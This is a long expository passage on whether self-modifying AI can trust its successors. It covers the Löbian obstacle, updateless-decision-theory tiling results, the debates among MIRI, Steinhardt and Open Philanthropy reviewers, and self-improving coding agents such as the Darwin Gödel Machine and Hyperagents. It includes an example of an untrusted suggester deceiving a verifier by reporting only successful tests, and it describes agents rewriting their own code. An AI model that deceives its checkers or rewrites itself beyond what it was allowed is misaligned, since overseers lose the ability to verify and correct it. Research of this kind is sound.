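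An estimator with this ability might go further than any proof system. Set theory can prove that it has a consistency proof for every finite selection of its own axioms but, like any consistent theory of this kind, it cannot prove its own consistency. The estimator could treat the proof for each finite selection as persuasive without seeing it, and conclude that set theory is almost surely consistent.

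Christiano and colleagues say that nobody can investigate such a rule properly without a clearer idea of how an estimator would work, and that they know of no estimator that meets even their basic requirements. They call the part of the appendix that contains the remark speculative and advise most readers to skip it. The idea itself also has a difficulty, because an argument for X being large does not settle the matter as a proof would, and there may be a better argument for X being small. How much weight the mere existence of an argument deserves depends on how often arguments of that kind mislead.

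*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes one part of self-trust precise. If an estimator's current estimate is 90.5, its prediction of its estimate after being given one more argument should also be 90.5. If it predicts a higher estimate, it should have raised the current one already. This requirement rules out bias that the estimator can predict, but the estimator can still be wrong in ways it doesn't predict.

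### Updateless agents

*Understanding Trust*, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport released in March 2025, returns to the question of what an agent would do to its later self. In this paper, one stage of an agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify that stage. This condition is weaker than the proof of safety that the 2013 model required, because an agent can meet it just by seeing no better alternative.

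The agents maximise expected utility according to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that decides using what it currently knows would then refuse, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent has no such reason, because it would pay anyway.

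UDT has two versions. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which can lead to poor coordination, while UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single step. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. It knows whether it is making the first or the second choice, but it doesn't remember the first when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its other choice is red, pressing red looks better, and it may end up with $5.

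### Three results and what they assume

The result follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron should then do no better than one that only pretends to solder and afterwards behaves as the rewired robot would have. Every policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent fixes all its responses in a single calculation, so no stage of it has to trust another, whereas powerful agents would have to do new thinking as new situations arise.

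UDT 1.0 decides separately in each situation. To prove a similar result for it, Demski and colleagues add the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when judged alone. This excludes cases like the two buttons. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself depends on assuming that its decisions fit together well.

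Their main result replaces this with five narrower assumptions about UDT 1.0.

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making the change is worth as much as pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
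- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest expected utility. The agent expects that whichever response belongs to the best combination of choices will be worth at least as much as that best combination.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose later by its usual rule is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. It does not need to know what it will choose.

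The proof compares a modification with ordinary actions.

1. Suppose the agent could act now to fix its response in a later situation. By fairness, this is worth as much as an ordinary action together with that response.
2. It is therefore worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can do at least as well by taking a suitable ordinary action and relying on the later response to be the one from the best combination, whatever that is.
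4. By action coordination, this is the response that its usual rule will select.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow that rule, so step 3 describes what it expects if it simply acts and leaves its later self alone.

The modification is therefore never strictly better. The agent reaches this conclusion from its decision rule, without listing future actions, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle in form.

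### Where the difficulty went

The argument depends most on the third assumption. If a later red response is worth 60 and a green one 50, the agent must expect "whatever I choose then" to be worth at least 60. An agent that sees an even chance of miscalculating and choosing green expects only 55, so it would rather commit to red now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. Diffractor's first condition, that "some action" is worth as much as the action actually taken, is much the same requirement.

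A successor of A1 might pass this test and still be dangerous, because all the probabilities are the agent's own. Suppose an agent is convinced that a sensor is 99 percent reliable, when its readings are random. It will expect a later self that follows the sensor to do well. It can satisfy all five assumptions, leave its later self alone and be mistaken each time it trusts the sensor. In the proof-based model, the soundness of the theory T was enough to make approval informative about the world. Here approval is informative only if the agent's initial probabilities are reasonable, and the theorem gives no reason to think they are.

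Comparing averages also removes a protection that the 2013 model had. An agent that acts only on proof won't accept any known risk of disaster, while an expected-utility maximiser will accept one if the likely gains are large enough. These risks add up over many rewrites. Using probabilities does remove the logical obstacle, since an agent can have confidence in a reasoner like itself without contradiction, but the tiling results depend on the assumption that this confidence is justified.

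### Agents that have not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches. The proof of the main theorem requires an agent to form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 reflection framework would be one foundation for this, but an impractical one. They would prefer logical induction, but it creates a problem for UDT in particular, which relies on the agent's initial beliefs. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has hardly begun to calculate.

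They illustrate their goal with a variant of the coin game in which the coin has an unknown bias and the predictor first shows the agent some trial flips. If the predictor takes those flips into account when it works out what the agent would do, a UDT agent should pay unless the chance of heads seems to be above 10 in 11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to.

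Nobody has yet worked out how to do this. One obstacle is that a full description of the inductor's beliefs on a given day is longer than any sentence it has priced so far, so it cannot easily have beliefs about what it will learn next. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences in unpublished work that the paper summarises, but these rules still allow an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make a tiling theorem possible, but do not prove one.

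The later manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the most demanding assumption. It argues that if the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. It also argues that, under further conditions, these errors shrink to zero on average for an agent that learns from its rewards. One condition is that the agent's response in one situation gives it no information about its response in another. The manuscript also proposes to drop this condition by requiring the agent to explore, the practice that made Diffractor's proof fail.

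An average error that tends to zero gives little protection against an irreversible mistake. An agent that misjudges a thousand of its first million decisions has an error rate of 0.1 percent, but one of those mistakes may be a permanent change to its own program. Demski and colleagues had already noted that a learning agent cannot find out how good such a change is, because the change's full consequences never arrive in finite time.

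## Whether the formal problem captured the worry: the dispute since 2013

The proof-based constructions and the later theorems about probability all concern whether an agent approves its successor. The original, broader worry was whether an AI that rewrites itself many times would still do what its designers intended. Since 2013, critics have questioned whether studying approval in a formal model helps with that worry. The main critics accept the argument from Löb's theorem. A few of the disagreements are about logic, but most are about what advanced AI will be like or which research is worth doing.

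### Gaps named in the 2013 paper

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out three gaps between what their model guarantees and what a designer would want, and they did not offer the model as a design for an AI.

One gap is that a successor can add goals its parent didn't have. The abstract quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes a repeating pattern in which the offspring's goals resemble the parent's, but A1 only has to prove that building A0 leads to G or N. A0 could write 2 and 6 in the registers and then fill the rest of the computer's memory with digits of π, and A1 could still approve it because the registers are correct. The extra goals can also accumulate. A0 will approve only successors that achieve both of its goals, but any of them may add a third.

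A designer can reply that G should include everything that matters, for example that nothing outside the registers changes. This works inside the model, but it moves the difficulty to writing down the goal, which MIRI treated as a separate research problem. The gap also depends partly on the model's yes-or-no goals. An agent that tries to achieve as much as possible has a reason to reject any extra goal that uses resources, while an agent that only has to meet a standard does not.

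Sensors cause another gap. Suppose the sum and the product are printed on a card that A0 will read with a camera. A0 then reasons from the premise "the card shows 8 and 12", which is not a theorem of T and could not have been proved by A1 in advance. Even if A1 trusted every theorem of T, that trust would not cover conclusions A0 draws from what it sees.

Part of this is easy to repair. A0 can prove the conditional statement "if the card shows 8 and 12, then writing 2 and 6 leads to G", and A1 can reason about all possible cards at once. But A1 must also know that the camera reads the card correctly, which arithmetic cannot establish. The designers can add the camera's reliability as an axiom, but then the guarantee holds only if the camera is in fact reliable. If they instead allow for a small chance of error, A1 no longer has a proof that A0 will do no damage.

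The remaining gap concerns the division of an agent into an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier. This division works because a valid proof stays valid whatever the verifier learns later, a property logicians call monotonicity. It therefore doesn't matter who found the proof or what else they found. Reasoning from evidence is not monotonic, because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that earlier facts supported.

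For example, suppose a suggester tests a new program 1,000 times and the program fails 30 times. The suggester then reports only 300 of the successes. The verifier can confirm that every reported test took place. Three hundred successes without a failure would normally suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent, but the true rate is 3 percent. The verifier could avoid the deception by choosing and running the tests itself, but it would then have to judge which evidence is relevant, which is much harder than checking a proof line by line.

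Nobody disputes these gaps. The gap about evidence is the most serious, because a realistic AI would have to learn about its surroundings, and the arrangement that makes it safe to use proofs from an untrusted source does not work for what the AI learns.

### Is it enough to attach a safety proof to every change?

In late 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, debated the obstacle's importance with Fallenstein in the comments on a LessWrong post, *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt thought MIRI had tried one very naive strategy, seen it fail and set out to develop a branch of logic to make it work, when it could have used existing methods.

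He described a program that records the state of the world and a number for its utility, and that has a routine for choosing actions. The program may replace this routine, but should first verify that from some point onwards the new routine always gives higher utility than the old one would have.

This is hard to verify for an arbitrary routine, but the program can choose to propose one that is easy to analyse. Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups. The program then draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The diagram includes every transition that happens, though it may also include some that never do. Because the diagram is finite, a computer can check it completely. Steinhardt said such techniques had been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems.

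For anyone who found this too restrictive, he suggested a more general rule that every proposed modification come with a safety proof. Some safe modifications have no such proof, so the program would have to do without them, but he did not think this a great loss.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from exactly this rule. Steinhardt had compared MIRI's argument to the familiar mistake of concluding that analysing programs is hopeless because no method can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. Fallenstein found the comparison annoying, because the difficulty was that the obstacle arises even for one simple change that everybody can see is harmless, not that some safe changes lack a proof.

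Steinhardt's rule seems safe because we assume that a change with a safety proof is safe. The designers can rely on this assumption, but Fallenstein was right that, as a matter of logic, an AI considering a successor with the same rule runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Steinhardt was not convinced that he would rely on that kind of reasoning. He thought a proof of safety should involve substantial analysis of the particular program. Fallenstein answered with the example of a long series of AIs, in which number 999,999 builds number 1,000,000 on principles that the human designers of the first AI do not understand. To prove the first AI safe, the designers have to argue that each AI in the series builds only safe AIs, because they cannot work through the details of the millionth. The first AI needs to be able to argue in the same way, since it does not understand the millionth either.

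Today's verification tools can prove, for example, that a loop must end because a counter goes down on each pass. Fallenstein expected that a self-improving AI would also need to prove that its successor will reason correctly about the successor it creates in turn. Whether Steinhardt's methods would suffice therefore depends on how far an AI's changes to itself go beyond what it can analyse directly.

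Another participant in the thread gave an example where they do not go far. An AI controls a robot arm in a box that contains baking equipment, a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI's cakes are poor, so the designers let the planner edit the AI's code, with the safety module still vetoing dangerous plans. Would the module reject a plan to replace a slow method of sorting a list with a faster one? If it allows such changes, would the AI still be unable to make the ones that matter?

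The module should be able to approve the new sorting method, because one can prove that both methods always produce the same list. That proof does not require the AI to trust anyone's reasoning. Replacing the planner with a more capable one is harder, and replacing the safety module brings back the problem that Fallenstein described. The example shows that a machine could improve a good deal before it met the obstacle, but it does not show how much of the improvement people worry about is of this easy kind.

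Steinhardt also found the argument for studying Löb's theorem very abstract, and wanted MIRI to test it against existing systems before anyone invested in the theory. Every case he could think of from his own work and that of his colleagues in program analysis counted against the argument. Fallenstein said the obstacle occurs in exact toy models, but admitted to having no example of a real self-rewriting AI that runs into it. Fallenstein saw no way to be more concrete, thinking that the relevant systems did not exist yet, since nobody could write down a generally intelligent AI of any kind that worked in the real world.

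### Ordinary confidence and a billion changes

Human beings do not reason by formal proof, and they trust themselves well enough to function. Fallenstein agreed that Löb's theorem does not obstruct ordinary human reasoning, but doubted that such reasoning was reliable enough.

To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein imagined Steinhardt's brain fully simulated on a computer. The simulated Steinhardt tries to become superintelligent while preserving his values. He considers billions of mostly small changes to himself, judging each with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein predicted that he would end up broken or with very different values, unless he realised how much confidence each change demanded and gave up on most of them. Fallenstein knew of no way for a person to reach that confidence without formally verified proofs.

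If the risks are independent and Steinhardt wants a 99 percent chance of keeping his values through a billion changes, each change can have a risk of failure of at most about one in 100 billion. If the risk were one in a million, which would be excellent by human standards, he should expect about a thousand failures.

The best argument for proofs here is that they concentrate most of the risk in a single set of assumptions. If the theory is sound, the proof checker works and the formal goal is right, the billionth change is as safe as the first, whereas an AI relying on ordinary judgement can make a new mistake with every change. But a mistake need not be fatal if the AI can notice and undo it, provided the change has not removed its motivation to do so. A proof also covers only what its formal description includes, so a faulty memory chip or a badly written goal can cause a program to fail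 even after someone has proved it correct.

Fallenstein then guessed that Steinhardt might expect a third kind of reasoning that resembles human thought, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt confirmed this was essentially his view. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such a method, since ordinary AI research would be unlikely to come across a safe one by itself unless nearly every way of reasoning could easily be made safe. Their main disagreement was therefore about what reliable reasoning in a future AI would look like, which the logic does not settle.

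### Christiano's essay and the reviews of 2016

Christiano had worked on the problem since MIRI's first workshop, but he doubted it was an important obstacle for AI safety. In an essay on Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he asked how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself and will very probably keep the same goal afterwards. He thought the key difficulty was that an agent cannot formally believe that whatever it believes is true. Without such trust, it is unclear why the agent should even think its own continued existence is valuable. The puzzle therefore extends beyond self-modification, as it does in the suicide test. Christiano agreed that this kind of reasoning raises open philosophical questions.

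He and Steinhardt were two of the four technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess five of MIRI's recent results in 2016. Two of the four wrote anonymous internal reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL, and Open Philanthropy published the reviews.

One of the two advisers endorsed Christiano's view but took the opposing case seriously. The adviser considered mathematical proof a powerful tool, saw a real gap in our understanding of how to apply it to systems like these, and thought that anyone who found the question easy had probably not engaged with it. Still, the adviser did not expect serious trouble for practical AI. A system that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use, such as how often it has been right before. Based on the recent history of AI, the adviser also thought that nobody was likely to understand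 the reasoning of practical systems well enough to prove strong claims about it, and expected engineers to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were.

The claim about probabilities is partly a matter of logic, and later work supports it, although Demski and colleagues needed strong assumptions for their tiling results. Evidence from past performance is also limited, because supporting a failure rate of one in 100 billion by testing alone would take roughly 300 billion independent trials without a failure. Those trials would have to resemble the situations that the system's more capable successor will face. A good track record will not satisfy people who think self-improvement requires this much reliability, but it may satisfy people who expect fewer risky changes, or mistakes that the AI can correct.

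The other adviser expected advanced AI to consist of heuristic reasoners, which use rules of thumb that usually work and turn to logic only when it helps, and thought we might also build AI tools that are not agents at all. The adviser was impressed by the technical work and thought the problem would be somewhat worthwhile if people were going to build agents that prove theorems, but considered this so improbable that they felt "really unexcited about this as safety research".

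### Soares on logic and heuristics

Soares replied on MIRI's behalf that it had never aimed to build practical AI out of theorem provers. The systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. He was concerned with reasoning about calculations too long to carry out, especially when the calculation is the reasoner's own program. Logic is already a well-developed mathematical tool for stating and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He was happy to use a better tool when one became available, and MIRI was trying to develop one by assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

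Soares argued that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that would not work. Self-reference can cause trouble in probabilistic reasoning as well as in logic, because sentences can refer to the reasoner's own probabilities. Anyone designing heuristics that can reason sensibly about themselves should therefore find out which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

This is a good reply to the view that being approximate is enough to avoid the problem. It is weaker against the view that systems trained on examples may never approximate any ideal method of reasoning. Human thinking did not begin as an approximation to a written-down logical system, and people who meet a self-referential paradox usually lose interest in it before it affects what they do. A trained AI might do the same, or it might fail in some other way that logic does not help us predict, so the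 disagreement is again about what AI will be like.

Soares thought it mattered little whether people use the AI as an agent or as a tool. He suspected a miscommunication if the problem seemed not to apply to tools, but he left the explanation for later.

### Would a large stock of axioms be enough?

The adviser who expected heuristic reasoners also suggested two easier ways around the obstacle. A designer could give the first agent enough layers of soundness axioms to last any chosen finite number of generations. Or the agent could have separate components and improve some of them, as long as each component kept certain fairly weak properties. The adviser knew that MIRI was aware of both options and that it found them unsatisfying.

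Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. The divided rule and Weaver's proposal both let an agent replace some parts of itself, but they do so by giving up something the 2013 model required, such as a single standard for all actions or the successor's freedom to act. Whether a modular design solves the problem depends on which of these requirements one keeps.

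The finite stock of layers works better than its place in the literature might suggest, because a designer can make it extremely large. An agent that starts with a million layers and rewrites itself every second will use them up in less than twelve days. But a designer can write 10^100 in a few characters and define the corresponding theory just as easily, and at the same rate that supply would outlast any machine. Even the last generation would still have all the axioms of T.

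Soares did not deny any of this, but he said that finite approaches "help in a sense" without reaching the underlying problem. MIRI was looking for obstacles to designing a safe AI that would remain even with unlimited computing power, such as a computer the size of Jupiter. It did not have arithmetical agents that it wanted to run, and it was not simply refusing to pick a big number. One of the obstacles is that the best existing models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves, and a parent's inability to trust its successor is a symptom of this. Soares thought such symptoms were often easy enough to treat in isolation, but he wanted to use this one to learn about "the underlying ailment".

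Both sides agree on the logic, including that the finite hierarchy works for as many generations as the designer chooses. They disagree about whether studying the remaining puzzle will lead to something useful. Soares admitted that choosing which puzzle to pursue is largely a matter of mathematical intuition. He hoped that people would be able to judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them. This is reasonable, but it means that in 2016 nobody could tell from the obstacle alone whether it was worth the effort.

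### Where Soares agreed with the reviewers

Soares mostly agreed with the adviser who had endorsed Christiano's view. Like the adviser, he thought we would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems we build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would not run into similar problems with reflection. He pointed out that people manage to more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and he considered its forthcoming work on logical induction a recent success.

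Soares thought the remaining disagreement lay elsewhere. Neither side expected people to have a deep understanding of how the first AI systems smarter than humans would reason, but Soares thought it would be much harder to make such systems safe without that understanding than Open Philanthropy's advisers did. He also disagreed with them about strategy, giving basic research a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI comes first.

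The same adviser had separated two versions of the problem, and the distinction explains much of the dispute. The narrow version is how to let an agent trust proofs in its own theory. The adviser considered Fallenstein and Kumar's approach to this very promising, but thought there were ways to avoid needing such trust. The broad version is that AI systems will help to build new AI systems, which involves some tricky reasoning. The adviser considered this problem real, but did not think the research was a productive step towards solving it. Defenders of the work can point to the importance of the broad problem and the progress on the narrow one, but they need to show that progress on the narrow problem helps with the broad one.

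Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's theoretical research had made relatively limited progress and had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it could fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. His doubts about the obstacle were therefore not a rejection of the research around it.

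### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research during the review. His assessment covered all of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which seeks a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions. This includes the problem of trusting a more capable successor, as well as decision theory, logical uncertainty and how an AI should model a world it is part of.

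Dewey and his colleagues tried for a long time to write down why MIRI considered this research so important, but the more detailed versions did not persuade them or seem to capture MIRI's views. He settled on a simpler case. People may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is capable enough, and even small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic. Designers will probably make many mistakes if they have no satisfying account of how the AI ought to reason, so they should develop that account first, as a kind of basic science.

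This argument does not involve Löb's theorem. The aim is to protect against mistakes nobody has thought of yet, so the argument does not depend on whether any particular puzzle will cause problems for a real machine. It is therefore harder to refute than the claim that self-improving AI will run into the Löbian obstacle, but it also gives less reason to study this obstacle rather than some other gap in the theory of reasoning.

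Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's approach would apply to the first advanced systems. He looked for cases in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI's reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working system, and found none. The closest thing to MIRI's research was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he knew of no one who had applied it to a real system. He also suspected that the concepts MIRI chose might fit neural networks poorly, even if a mathematician could describe a network in those terms.

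He also gave weight to the opinions of other researchers. In the 2013 thread, one participant had argued that experts in AI and theorem proving either ignored or rejected MIRI's claims about the obstacle, most likely because MIRI had overestimated its discovery. Dewey was more careful and allowed for poor communication and MIRI's position outside academia. He thought those factors explained why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a real advance in philosophy. But there he could rely on a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously and thought well of it. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers for reliable agent design, while several had taken up other problems that MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values.

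These doubts led Dewey to give mature research of this kind about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he saw a more promising alternative, which was to train AI systems directly to reason as people do, using human demonstrations and human approval of each way of reasoning. He drew heavily on Christiano for this view and thought it about 75 percent likely that this alternative looked better than MIRI's approach.

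These figures are one person's judgement, and Dewey expected some of them to be wrong. A 10 percent chance of significantly reducing a catastrophic risk is also not negligible. The main point of his comparison is that research on trust between agents has to be more useful than whatever else the same people could do, and showing that the problem is real does not establish that. Dewey acknowledged that he would become more optimistic about MIRI's approach if training on human reasoning turned out to have serious problems.

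### Demski's answer in 2024

By 2024 even Abram Demski, a leading researcher on tiling, had given up the Löbian version of the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, he asked for help with the more general question of when one agent will deliberately modify another. A property tiles if, whenever both agents have it, neither will remove it when modifying the other. This definition does not mention proofs, and it applies to safety properties as well as goals.

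A commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was. To the commenter, research on it seemed necessary for making an AI safe while it rewrote itself into a superintelligence, but it added considerable difficulty. The commenter preferred systems in which the learning method stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very capable. Showing that such an AI has desirable properties might be easier because it wouldn't require a theory of unlimited self-modification. The commenter said current deep learning seemed to fit this description.

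Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. Results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough, and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also considered expected value a better way to understand agents. He preferred proving safety properties of the system as a whole to proving logically that every single action is safe. The system-level proof would include showing that these properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and someone would then have to check what happens when those assumptions are not exactly true.

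He still expected reasoning similar to Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hoped to replace the theorem with Payor's lemma. The lemma states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Its proof is short:

1. x → (□x → x) is true by plain logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x) follows by necessitation and distribution.
3. □x → x follows from line 2 and the supposition.
4. □(□x → x) follows from line 3 by necessitation.
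5. x follows from line 4 and the supposition.

This proof, unlike Löb's, needs no self-referential sentence and no step from □φ to □□φ. It also works better with probabilities. Line 2 needs distribution only to pass from a theorem "if x then y" to "if □x then □y". That step still holds for a coherent reasoner when the box means "has a probability of at least 90 percent", because a statement is never less probable than something that implies it. To apply the lemma to cooperation, let x be the statement that every agent in a group cooperates. If each agent cooperates whenever it can prove □x → x, they all cooperate.

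Demski therefore agreed that the proof-based version of the problem was not the one to work on, but he did not agree that a fixed learning method would let researchers avoid questions about self-modification. If people do not know what algorithm a training process has produced, they cannot rule out that it contains a smaller agent with its own views on whether to improve itself. Showing what the process would eventually converge to does not help much, because an interesting learning system takes too long to converge. The commenter thought that a good enough guarantee would also show that any such inner agent was too limited to start rewriting itself, but doubted that people could learn how to train a system with that guarantee within two decades.

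## Self-modifying programs that test their changes or carry proofs, 2003 to 2026

In 2013 Fallenstein knew of no real self-rewriting AI that ran into the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have since built programs that edit their own code over dozens of generations, and the obstacle has not stopped these programs. Several are named after a 2003 design that does run into it.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

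Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

1. The starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs.
2. The searcher has axioms about the hardware, the starting program itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life.
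3. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more time. Each can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
4. The search succeeds when one of them proves that switching to the candidate at a stated time has higher utility than carrying on with the present software.
5. The machine switches. The candidate can overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, so even the proof searcher can change.

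If the machine kept its current program, it would keep searching for rewrites, so the theorem in step 4 also shows that waiting for a better candidate is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is the best one available if the axioms are consistent. That conclusion requires the axioms to be sound, because consistent axioms can still include a false claim about the environment, which might let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

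Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He also points out that a single theorem must justify all the later rewrites that the present one affects, which makes it hard to prove. Fallenstein and Soares observe that their own agent, with its suggester and verifier, becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback is to keep using the same design at later steps. The suggester then has great difficulty proving what the verifier requires.

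Suppose the candidate differs only in that its proof searcher is twice as fast. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that this benefit outweighs the small loss from switching. But a faster searcher mainly lets the machine adopt proved rewrites sooner, which helps only if proved rewrites really are improvements. The machine needs the soundness schema for its own axioms to establish that in general.

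Some rewrites avoid the problem. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the starting program begins with a long set-up, although repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. This proof is directly about the new program's actions, so it doesn't depend on any proof the new program might find later.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

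For most changes to a practical AI system, nobody can prove that the change will help. A new testing tool, for example, may confuse a coding agent (a language model combined with ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions) if the tool was designed for a different setup. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system that modifies a coding agent's code and tests the changes instead of requiring a proof.

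1. An archive holds all the working versions. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files.
2. The system selects a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance of selection.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature, which it then adds to its code to produce a new agent.
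4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

These task counts are for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems in Python projects. The language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed.

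After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The scores reflect the language models used, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The increase is evidence about the method, because both agents used the same model and only the code around it had changed. For example, the agent learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The new code also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 percent.

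Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress slowed early. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two agents in the line leading to the best one scored lower than their parents before the line overtook all earlier versions. A Gödel machine could have made those two changes only by first proving that they would eventually help.

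The search also made the results look somewhat better than they were, because keeping whichever agents do best on a small sample selects partly for luck. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, about seven points more than on the full benchmark.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

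### Hyperagents and an editable method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, both the test and the self-modification are programming tasks, so an agent that gets better at one should also get better at the other. An agent that writes poetry would not have this advantage, because writing better poems would not make it better at editing its own code. The agent also could not edit the procedure that turns test results into suggestions for new features, which the designers had written for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too.

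A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code.

1. The archive starts with one simple hyperagent. Its task agent passes the task to a language model and returns the answer.
2. The system selects a parent in much the same way as before.
3. The parent's meta agent receives the program's code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. It may change any part of the code.
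4. The new hyperagent attempts a few tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. The new hyperagent joins the archive. If the system later selects it as a parent, its own, possibly rewritten, meta agent makes the next changes.

The language model and the set of tasks stay fixed. In the main experiments, parent selection and the evaluation method also stay fixed.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On a second task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, accuracy rose from zero to 71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 75 percent. Part of that gain came from learning how to reply, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. On a third task, designing rewards to train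 a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on the last two tasks. After people rewrote its fixed procedure for those tasks, it scored 59 percent and 0.348. The hyperagents, which were produced by automatic search, scored higher than this human redesign, but the difference was not statistically significant.

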